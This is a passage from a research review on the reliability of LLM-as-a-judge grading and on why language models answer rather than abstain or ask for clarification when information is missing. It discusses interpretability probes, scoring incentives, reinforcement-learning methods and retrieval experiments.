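*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model's grading was unreliable even though it had a reference answer. The study tested three models on the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment on an invented dispute. The official exam committee marked the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and a list of 12 points from the correct solution.

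| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total | Committee's mark for use of law (of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for use of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three and GPT-4o would have passed them all. The committee and GPT-4o were much closer on language and style.

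GPT-4o did notice at least one legal error. The official solution relied on Article 107(2) of the procurement law, under which the buyer should have asked the bidder for its missing documents. The judgment by Bielik, a Polish model, instead cited Article 107(3) as a reason not to allow them. GPT-4o called this a "minor discrepancy" and took off two points. It already had the correct article and had noticed the mismatch, so giving it the answer again would hardly have helped.

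The model may still have lacked the committee's standards. The marking instructions gave a maximum for each criterion but left out how many points to deduct for a wrong article and the rule that a fundamental error disqualifies a candidate. Experienced examiners already know these things. A scale describing what earns 0, 15 or 30 points might have brought the marks closer together, though Karp and colleagues did not test one.

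The study covers only three texts on one dispute, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. The committee also knew that AI had written the texts, which may have lowered its marks. Its members said the work was so poor that knowing this made no difference.

Grading can be much better when the judge has a reference answer. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of models' skills in second-language teaching, the best judge was DeepSeek V3.2 with a reference answer, which matched human graders 91% of the time. Measuring how much the reference contributed would require running the same judge on the same answers without it.

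### Consistent verdicts can be wrong

GPT-4o gave each of three texts the same 28 points for the use of law, but the committee thought all three deserved none. Chehbouni and colleagues use the social sciences' distinction between reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if the results reflect what it is supposed to measure. Random errors make a judge unreliable, while systematic errors, such as rewarding legal-sounding prose instead of correct law, make it invalid. Running the judge again won't reveal a systematic error.

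Judges can agree with each other and still grade incorrectly. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a test of learning from everyday documents and conversations, had three models grade the same answers against detailed checklists. Each pair of models agreed more than 93% of the time. The scores are therefore unlikely to depend on which of the three does the grading, but all three could share a bias from similar training.

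Researchers usually check a model judge's validity by comparing its scores with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that the model and the people may not be scoring the same thing. In SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings of summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 by whether sentences were well written and grammatical. One later study had a model rate fluency from 1 to 3 and added word choice to the definition, while another gave the model no definition. The human ratings can also be inconsistent, so a high correlation with them is only as informative as the ratings are.

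Some judges are not even consistent. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 models as judges of computer code and found that all of them were sensitive to changes such as reordering the answers, renaming variables or adding misleading comments.

### Where model judges work well

Model judges do best when the criteria are explicit and the evidence is complete. In preparing for the Polish exam, Karp and colleagues used models to check formal requirements, such as when the appeal was filed, what fee the appellant paid and whether the other side received a copy. On 101 cases that a researcher had checked by hand, GPT-4.1 correctly answered about 99% of yes-or-no questions and 98% of questions about dates, amounts and counts. The answers are short and a person can verify them in the file, which is not true of judgements about the quality of a legal argument.

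For less mechanical grading, developers can test candidate judges before relying on one. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, had three legal experts grade answers to at least 10% of the questions in each area of law. It chose Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview as the judge because that model's scores followed the experts' most closely. Such a test can reveal that a judge rewards polished but incorrect work, if the sample includes some.

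If an exam case didn't specify whether a representative had attached a power of attorney, Karp and colleagues' system treated the requirement as met. That is sensible in an exam, where the description includes most of what matters. In a real appeal, the document might be missing, so even a formal check can overlook a gap in the evidence.

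## Measurements inside the model as it decides whether to answer

If a model answers "50 mg" without being told the dog's weight, its reply doesn't show whether it failed to detect that the weight was missing or detected this and answered anyway. To distinguish the two cases, researchers examine the numbers a model computes before it writes the first word of its reply. If models held no information about what is missing, as the 2021 argument implies, these numbers would not differ systematically between answerable and unanswerable questions.

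### What researchers can measure

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the token's internal state. Every layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token's state at a time. Each head and each MLP adds its output to the state.

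After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for every possible next token. A token that scores 3 points higher than another is about 20 times as probable ($e^3 \approx 20$).

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal state whether a question is answerable. A successful probe shows that the state contains relevant information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change part of the model's computation and see whether the reply changes. They can remove an attention head or an MLP, amplify its output, or add a chosen list of numbers to the internal state, which is called steering.

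### Recognising familiar names

In an early study of this kind, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small Gemma 2 models about the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the models' internal state into separate patterns. One pattern appeared at known names such as LeBron James, and another at unfamiliar ones such as Wilson Brown, a made-up player. The second pattern also distinguished the invented film "20 Angry Men" from the real "12 Angry Men".

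Strengthening the unknown-name pattern made the smallest model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and a question about a famous player. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model so it could no longer produce the pattern. Strengthening the known-name pattern made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, but this change reduced refusals only slightly on average. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

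The patterns also affected how the models recalled facts. Some attention heads retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and the unknown-name pattern reduced that attention.

Ferrando and colleagues found the patterns using the base model, and the same patterns controlled refusals in the chat model made from it. This suggests that the model learned to separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, and that post-training connected this distinction to refusing.

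Such a mechanism can misfire when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. For example, a model may have read a lot about a scientist but never learned their birthday. Name recognition also helps little with the dog, because every word in the owner's message is familiar. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work linked misfires to hallucination but did not explain why a model still answers when it shows internal signs of a problem.

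### Scoring the choice between answering and abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues studied ten assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They drew up an abstention set $\mathcal{A}$ of 17 tokens that often begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot". All other tokens belong to the commitment set $\mathcal{C}$. If $z_t(x)$ is the score of token $t$ after input $x$, the commit-abstain margin is

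$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x).$$

The model leans towards answering when the margin is zero or more, and towards abstaining when it is negative. The direction indicated by the margin agreed with the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

The best reply to the dog's owner is "How much does she weigh?", but the margin would count it as a commitment because its first word, "How", is not among the 17 tokens. The experiment therefore measures admissions of ignorance, which are only one form of abstention.

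Nguyen and colleagues measured how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The average over ten models and three datasets was 0.811, and every combination of model and dataset scored above 0.5, so the margin tended to be higher for answerable questions in all of them.

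Even so, the margin was zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues present this as the central failure. But their detailed results also show that the models leaned towards abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions, so they were not biased towards answering overall. The averages for the ten models differ by dataset:

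| Why some questions are unanswerable | Leaned towards answering unanswerable questions | Leaned towards abstaining on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer (KUQ) | 33% | 24% |
| The passage doesn't support an answer (SQuAD 2.0) | 39% | 22% |
| A needed document is missing (MuSiQue) | 10% | 42% |

The questions with a missing document most resemble the dog's case, and on that dataset the main error was abstaining too often. Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards answering on fewer than 2% of the unanswerable questions, but towards abstaining on 74% of the answerable ones.

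### Finding the components responsible

Each token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, so Nguyen and colleagues could split the margin into one contribution per component (a head or an MLP):

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_{k} v_k(x).$$

Here $v_k(x)$ is the contribution of component $k$, positive if it pushes towards answering and negative if it pushes towards abstaining, and $\kappa(x)$ collects the remaining terms. (The split treats a final rescaling step as fixed.)

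In one example, Llama 3.2 3B had to say whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The dataset classes this as an open research problem, but the model answered yes. The MLP in layer 19 contributed +8.3 to a total margin of +7.9. Two later MLPs contributed −2.3 and −2.7, which was not enough to reverse the margin. Whether the answer was a mistake is debatable, since a cautious doctor might also say yes.

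To find out which components matter across many questions, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each of about 80 candidates per model. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output. They left the model's own weights unchanged and adjusted only the gates, $G$, to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x}(2y-1)\,\Delta(x \mid G),$$

where $B$ is the number of questions in a batch and $y$ is 1 for an answerable question and 0 for an unanswerable one. This rewards gate settings that raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.

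Nguyen and colleagues then continued the adjustment in two runs, one with added pressure to open every gate and one with added pressure to close every gate. The gates of irrelevant components followed the pressure. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open.

These components form the commit-abstain circuit, which made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's heads and MLPs, with a median of 5.2%. Its contributions alone gave the margin the right sign for 88% of questions.

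In every model, commitment components outnumbered abstention components in the first 60% of the layers. The running total rose towards answering until about 80% of the way through, whether the model ended up wrongly answering or correctly abstaining. It then dropped sharply on the questions where the model abstained. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that earlier layers build up commitment and later layers correct it, often by too little. However, abstention components came later than commitment components by an average of 14% of the network's depth in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 2% in Gemma 3 4B.

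### Removing and strengthening components

When the researchers removed the commitment components, models switched from abstaining to answering on 32% of questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3%. The components' name suggests the opposite effect. The AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed the same number of components at random.

The definition of the two groups probably explains this. A gate tends to stay open if the component contributes more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, whatever the sign of those contributions. A component that contributes −0.5 on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones would therefore count as commitment-promoting, even though it always pushes towards abstaining and removing it would make the model answer more. So these components seem to help separate answerable questions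 from unanswerable ones, and "commitment-promoting" is a misleading name for at least some of them.

On average, removing the abstention components had the expected effect, switching models from abstaining to answering on 17% of questions and from answering to abstaining on 8%. But in four of the ten models, switches to abstaining outnumbered switches to answering.

Nguyen and colleagues also tripled the output of each group:

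| Change | Answered unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Commitment components tripled | 42% | 21% |
| Abstention components tripled | 20% | 42% |

Tripling the abstention components made the model answer unanswerable questions less often, by about ten percentage points, but made it decline answerable ones more often, by about the same amount. This is evidence against the idea that the correction is simply too weak, since strengthening it on every question just makes the model more cautious. A useful correction would have to be stronger specifically on unanswerable questions.

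The two groups differed more when the researchers multiplied the components' output by 1,000. Amplifying the commitment components nearly eliminated abstention on answerable questions, but amplifying the abstention components did not stop the models from answering 26% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the abstention components cannot guarantee abstention by themselves. However, output amplified this much outweighs everything else in the model's state, so the result is weak evidence of how the components behave in normal use.

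### Reading the circuit directly

The circuit's individual contributions contain more information than their sum. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict from these contributions whether a question was answerable. If the estimated probability was too low, the system abstained. This policy was right on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for a policy based on the sign of the margin. It also cut abstention on answerable questions from 32% to 13%.

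Training on labelled examples, which the margin did not have, could explain part of such a gain. But a similar network that read randomly chosen components outside the circuit was right on only 69% of questions, so the choice of components mattered. The circuit isn't the only place to find the information, though. HaMI, an existing detector that reads the whole internal state as the model writes, reached 79%.

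The policy also beat the margin by an average of 7 percentage points on two datasets it wasn't trained on. This shows that the models contained information they didn't fully use. The policy decides only whether to abstain and doesn't identify the missing fact, so it wouldn't necessarily help the dog's owner.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Even with a perfect signal that information is missing, a model's confidence in its answer could still lead it to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence affects abstention. They first gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to abstain. For each answer, they calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities and calibrated it on a separate set of questions.

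They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and warned that some might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o had been right 64% of the time in the first round. In the second, it abstained on 57% of the questions and was right on 69% of those it answered. Its confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second much better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

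Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to these choices:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $C$ is confidence, $D$ is a difficulty score and the $\beta$ values come from the data. By their estimate, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. The change was gradual, with each 10-point rise in confidence lowering the chance of abstention by about 12 points.

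The 77% figure may be too high. Their supplementary table gives a curve based on confidence alone, $\sigma(2.746 - 4.871\,C)$, which crosses 50% at a confidence of about 56%. Difficulty added little to the prediction, so it is unclear why including it would move the crossing point so far. The main result, that GPT-4o abstained more when it was less confident, doesn't depend on the exact figure.

A correlation like this could arise even if confidence didn't affect abstention. To test causation, Kumaran and colleagues needed to alter the model's internal state, so they used Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public. They took 25 correct answers in which the model strongly preferred an option over abstaining and 25 in which the preference was weak. They then subtracted the average state of the weak-preference group from that of the strong-preference group to get a "high-confidence" direction.

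They then added or subtracted small multiples of this direction while the model processed 500 other questions. The model abstained on about 28% of questions without steering. This rose to 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 59% with the low-confidence push and 54% with the high-confidence push.

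Statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in probability between abstaining and the real options, and 26% to a change in how the model acted on its confidence. This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the model's confidence in being right does, because the researchers built the direction from cases that differed in how strongly the model preferred answering to abstaining. A direction that represented only "don't choose option 5" might have produced a similar result.

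In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by instructing the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its earlier confidence still predicted which questions it would answer. But it followed the rule only loosely, since at 80% confidence it abstained half the time when the threshold was 46%.

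None of these questions left out information, so the experiments concern gaps in a model's knowledge. They suggest why a model might answer the dog's owner without knowing the dog's weight. If the model is confident in "50 mg" because 10 kg is a convenient weight for an example, a mechanism that relies on confidence will not stop it from answering.

Steering may also fail on these confident errors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that steering models towards abstention changed their confident errors only when it was strong enough to affect correct answers too. In a Llama model, one such intervention raised abstention by 40 percentage points on confident errors and 33 points on correct answers.

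### What the signals may be detecting

A probe can succeed by picking up the style of a question. In some datasets, unanswerable questions tend to be philosophical or about the future, while answerable ones are about ordinary facts. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this on SelfAware, one of the two datasets on which Nguyen and colleagues checked their policy. A classifier that used only the wording of the questions did almost as well as a probe of the models' internal states. The paper concludes that the internal signal is real, but that on SelfAware most of it is also available from the wording.

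This may help explain why Nguyen and colleagues' policy did best on KUQ, where the unanswerable questions are about unsolved problems and future events. It was right on 92% of those questions, compared with 75% on SQuAD 2.0 and 77% on MuSiQue.

The objection is weaker for MuSiQue, because removing a document doesn't change the wording of the question. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions best on that dataset, with an average AUROC of 0.86. However, the removed document may have contained words that match the question, and a model could respond to their absence without identifying the missing fact.

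Other work suggests the signal is not tied to a single dataset. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) looks for a direction in the model's internal state that consistently indicates unanswerable questions across datasets and also influences whether the model abstains. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) finds that a signal learned from one dataset transfers to others with the same kind of gap, such as a fact missing from the question. A probe for unsolved problems may therefore be a poor test of whether a model notices a missing weight.

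Together, these results are strong evidence that models hold some information about what is missing. They do not show that the models understand the questions, since a statistical cue can be enough to separate two sets of text. A more demanding test would replace the dog's weight with her age and check whether the signal appears.

### Separating design from training

All ten models in the circuit study are post-trained transformers. If they share a pattern of early commitment and late correction, the cause could be their layered design or the similar ways developers train assistants. Kumaran and colleagues also leave open whether training explains why some models abstain more readily than others. In their second round, abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%.

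In one comparison, training improved a model's abstention without changing its design. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, handled abstention correctly. The original model scored 79.4%. Adding a probe that interrupted its reasoning when the question looked unanswerable gave 79.2%, while training the same network with different rewards gave 83.4%. The probe may have had little to add because the original model's instructions already told it to stop if information was missing.

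That experiment did not measure the commit-abstain circuit, so it doesn't show whether the new rewards changed the late correction. Gu and colleagues measured a gap between detection and abstention, but they too looked at what models write, not at their internal states.

Researchers could separate the two causes by recording one base model's margin and component contributions before any post-training. They would then train two copies of the model on the same questions, half of which lack a necessary fact. One copy would earn rewards only for correct definite answers. The other would also earn rewards for asking for the missing fact, and lose them for asking when the fact was present. The margin would have to count these requests as abstention, which it does not do with the current token sets.

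If the late correction became reliable only in the second copy, and stayed reliable on new kinds of missing fact, training would be the better explanation for its weakness. If it was still unreliable after extensive training, the network's design would become a more plausible cause. To confirm that, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on a network with a different design, using the same data and rewards, and find that the weakness disappeared.

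## Experiments that change training, scoring, prompts or retrieval

Several groups have run experiments close to the one just described, training the same architecture with different rewards, though they measured only the model's replies. These experiments give the most direct evidence about why models answer when information is missing. If a transformer's reply gives a dose before extra training but requests the dog's weight afterwards, the architecture cannot be the whole reason for the first reply. If the reply doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the architecture, the training examples or the reward could be responsible.

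Other experiments leave the network's weights alone too and change only the instructions or the documents that a model receives.

### Why guessing pays

Under the usual scoring, a wrong answer earns at least as much as "I don't know", so guessing can never lower a model's expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

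Now suppose that a right answer still earns one point but each error costs $L$ points. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for guessing is

$$p - L(1-p),$$

which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of $L = 3$ points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. A model with a 25% chance of being right would score $0.25 - 3 \times 0.75 = -2$ on average, so it should abstain and score 0. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 90% with a penalty of 9. A test can create the same incentive without penalties by giving $L/(1+L)$ points for abstaining.

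Even a small penalty for errors would discourage guessing the dog's dose. With 25 equally likely doses, a guess is right 4% of the time, so abstaining is better whenever the penalty exceeds 1/24 of a point. For the patient whose symptoms indicate a common infection in 99 cases out of 100, abstaining is better only if the penalty exceeds 99 points.

The choice of score can change which model looks better on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on it, first with the questions alone and then with a note that only correct answers would earn credit.

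| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told that only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made almost four times as many errors. If each error lost one point, o4-mini would score −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. The added note cut GPT-5-mini's abstention from 63% to under 2% without any change to the network, so how often it guessed depended heavily on how the prompt described the scoring.

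### Stating the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether announcing the scoring rule would make a simple safeguard against errors worth using. The safeguard has the model answer each question twice and judge whether the answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". The table shows average scores per question without and with the safeguard.

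| Model | No rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On an ordinary accuracy test, the safeguard lowers every model's score because it discards some right answers along with the wrong ones. A developer who cared about leaderboards would leave it out. With the rule stated, it helps all four models. (When errors cost nothing, the safeguard works differently: it picks the better of the two answers and never abstains.)

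Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1 per error, GPT-5 scored 0.05 if the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 if it did. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the prompt stated the rule, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but they remained overconfident.

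This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution, but weaker evidence that they caused the habit, because the researchers did not retrain any models. SimpleQA's questions are complete, so the experiment tests gaps in the models' knowledge rather than in the questions. The safeguard would miss a model that always assumes a 10 kg dog, because it would answer "50 mg" both times. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

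### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Gu and colleagues did retrain models, using questions with missing facts. To separate failures to notice a gap from failures to act on it, they had a model judge read each model's reasoning and final answer. This gave three measures for under-specified questions:

- the detection rate, the share of questions where the reasoning recognises that information is missing
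- the abstention rate, the share where the final answer abstains
- abstention after detection, the second figure divided by the first

The detection-to-abstention gap is the difference between the first two. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the problem in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%, so it answered more than half of the questions where it had written that something was missing.

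The researchers first tried plain reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes eight replies, GPT-4o classifies them, and the training makes replies with above-average rewards more likely. The rewards were:

| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Under-specified | abstains | +1 |
| Under-specified | answers | 0 |
| Answerable | correct answer | +1 |
| Answerable | wrong answer | 0 |
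| Answerable | abstains | −1 |

These rewards imply a confidence threshold. Suppose a model is sure it can solve the problem if nothing is missing, and let $u$ be the probability that something is. Abstaining earns $u - (1-u) = 2u - 1$ on average and answering earns $1 - u$, so abstaining is better when $u$ is above two thirds. However, a wrong answer to a complete question earns more than abstaining on it, so the rewards favour guessing when nothing is missing but the model doesn't know the answer.

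The paper's own method, Judge-Then-Solve, adds a fixed sequence of steps. The model first lists what the question provides, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and writes "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it writes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning and abstain. The model learns this format from 1,091 examples before reinforcement learning begins. It then earns extra reward for following the format and for giving a final reply that matches its verdict. A small adjustment of at most 0.1 points favours shorter reasoning when the model wrongly answers an under-specified question.

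Gu and colleagues trained two models mainly on mathematics problems, then tested them on similar problems and on four parts of AbstentionBench that cover history, mathematics, science and medicine.

| Model | Method | Detected | Abstained | Abstained after detecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B | none | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek 14B | instruction to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
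| DeepSeek 14B | plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | none | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | instruction to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% |

(The paper is inconsistent about Qwen3's detection rate after plain reinforcement learning, giving 77.8% in the text and 69.4% in the results table. The higher figure would mean that the model still answered about 18% of the questions on which it detected a problem, and the lower one about 8%.)

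Plain reinforcement learning tripled Qwen3's abstention rate, from 21.1% to 63.6%, without changing the network's design. The instruction to check first did slightly better without any training. Much of the original failure therefore came from the models' default behaviour.

The figures in the last column are near-perfect partly because the method rewards a model for stopping as soon as it writes "UNANSWERABLE". The remaining errors are mostly failures to detect that information is missing. Judge-Then-Solve left Qwen3's detection rate at about 73%, roughly where the instruction had brought it, so the model still answered more than a quarter of the under-specified questions. It did improve DeepSeek's detection rate, by 24 percentage points over plain reinforcement learning.

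Judge-Then-Solve also made the models decline some answerable questions. The share they attempted fell from 100% to 92.4% for DeepSeek and 94.7% for Qwen3. The reported share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3. Gu and colleagues call this trade-off mild, but the reported share correct may leave out questions on which the model abstained. In one variant of the method, it is higher than the share attempted, which is possible only if abstentions are left out. If the same is true here, correct answers as a share of all answerable questions fell from about 92% to 80% for DeepSeek and from about 98% to 88% for Qwen3.

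Plain reinforcement learning led the models to skip far fewer answerable questions, and both still attempted at least 99% of them. It also didn't reduce overall performance on Omni-MATH, a set of very hard problems, where the share that Qwen3 solved in at least one of eight tries went from 86.4% to 86.9%. Gu and colleagues ran each kind of training only once per model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

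### Does looking things up help?

A system that can look up the dog's medical record also needs to recognise when the documents it retrieves don't contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

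Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition correctly to 93% of 115 hand-labelled cases. Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to sort the questions in three standard test sets by whether their context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, models still gave the right answer 35% to 62% of the time, often because they had learned the fact in training and sometimes because a yes-or-no question is easy to guess. A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose these correct answers.

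Instead, the researchers combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict whether an answer would be wrong. The system abstains when the predicted risk is above a cut-off, which its operator can lower to get fewer but more accurate answers. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10% in the better cases. Adding the label made no difference for a Gemma model on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts.

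They also tried training models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer. The retrained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, and Mistral 3 abstained more but gave fewer correct answers. Training a model on examples of abstention seems less reliable than rewarding it for abstaining at the right time, although Gu and colleagues used different models and tests.

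Models abstained less often when given retrieved documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Much of that change is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer. A fairer test would use questions that no document can answer.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. Searching raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of the fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Correct abstention across the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

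Questions that lacked a necessary detail, like the dog owner's, were the hardest even without search. The nine models abstained on 28% of them without the search tool and 22% with it. A search for the owner's question would probably return dosing guides with worked examples for dogs of various weights, and no web page would contain the information that this dog's weight is unknown.

Models abstained far more often when the search results suggested that a question had no answer. Xie and colleagues sorted the results for unanswerable questions into documents that seemed to support an answer and documents that suggested there was none. Six models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time when every relevant document seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when every one suggested there was none. The two sets of figures come from different questions, so the documents may not explain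 the whole difference. When the researchers added to the collection ten documents per question that suggested there was no answer, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool ranked them too low.

Instructions had a larger effect. Telling the six models that abstaining was acceptable raised correct abstention from 50% to 60% on average, and showing them examples raised it to 63%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two percentage points in each case. A system prompt also raised abstention in AbstentionBench. Even with the best instructions, the models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

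### Training models to ask

A model that answers "I don't know" protects the dog's owner from a wrong dose but doesn't give her the right one. According to *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), more than half of 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant lacked critical information, and models asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The paper attributes the low rate to post-training in which developers mostly reward a direct answer to a single message, so a clarifying question earns little reward because its benefit comes only in the next turn.

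A model has to learn both when to ask and what to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that instructions alone were not enough: models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. They therefore reward a question by how much the user's reply helps. If $a$ is the correct answer, $x$ the conversation so far and $r$ the user's reply, the reward is in essence

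$$\log p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, r) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability given by a separate copy of the model that does not change during training. If the dog's weight raises the probability of the right dose from 1/25 to nearly 1, asking for it earns about $\ln 25 \approx 3.2$. Asking for her name earns nothing. A second reward, positive or negative, depends on whether the request really was ambiguous, so that the model doesn't learn to question everyone.

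In *Asking What Matters* (2026), researchers removed details from real software problem reports and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,000 examples of suitable questions. Trained only on these examples, the model often asked about details the report already contained, and it reused stock questions whatever the problem was. The researchers then added reinforcement learning with rewards aimed at both faults.

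*SpeakRL* (2025) trained models to ask for clarification when requests were ambiguous. The models succeeded more often at the task, and their dialogues were shorter even counting the questions, presumably because they spent fewer turns correcting mistakes.

A model can also give a conditional answer, such as "for a 10 kg dog, 50 mg". *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) rewards reasoning models for asking a question, answering conditionally or abstaining, but not for making up a value. The training covers only single replies, so the model never has to use what the user says next. The training problems are altered logic problems. The same list of acceptable behaviours determines both the rewards and the test scores, so a high score could partly reflect how well the model has learned that list.

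### Interrupting the reasoning

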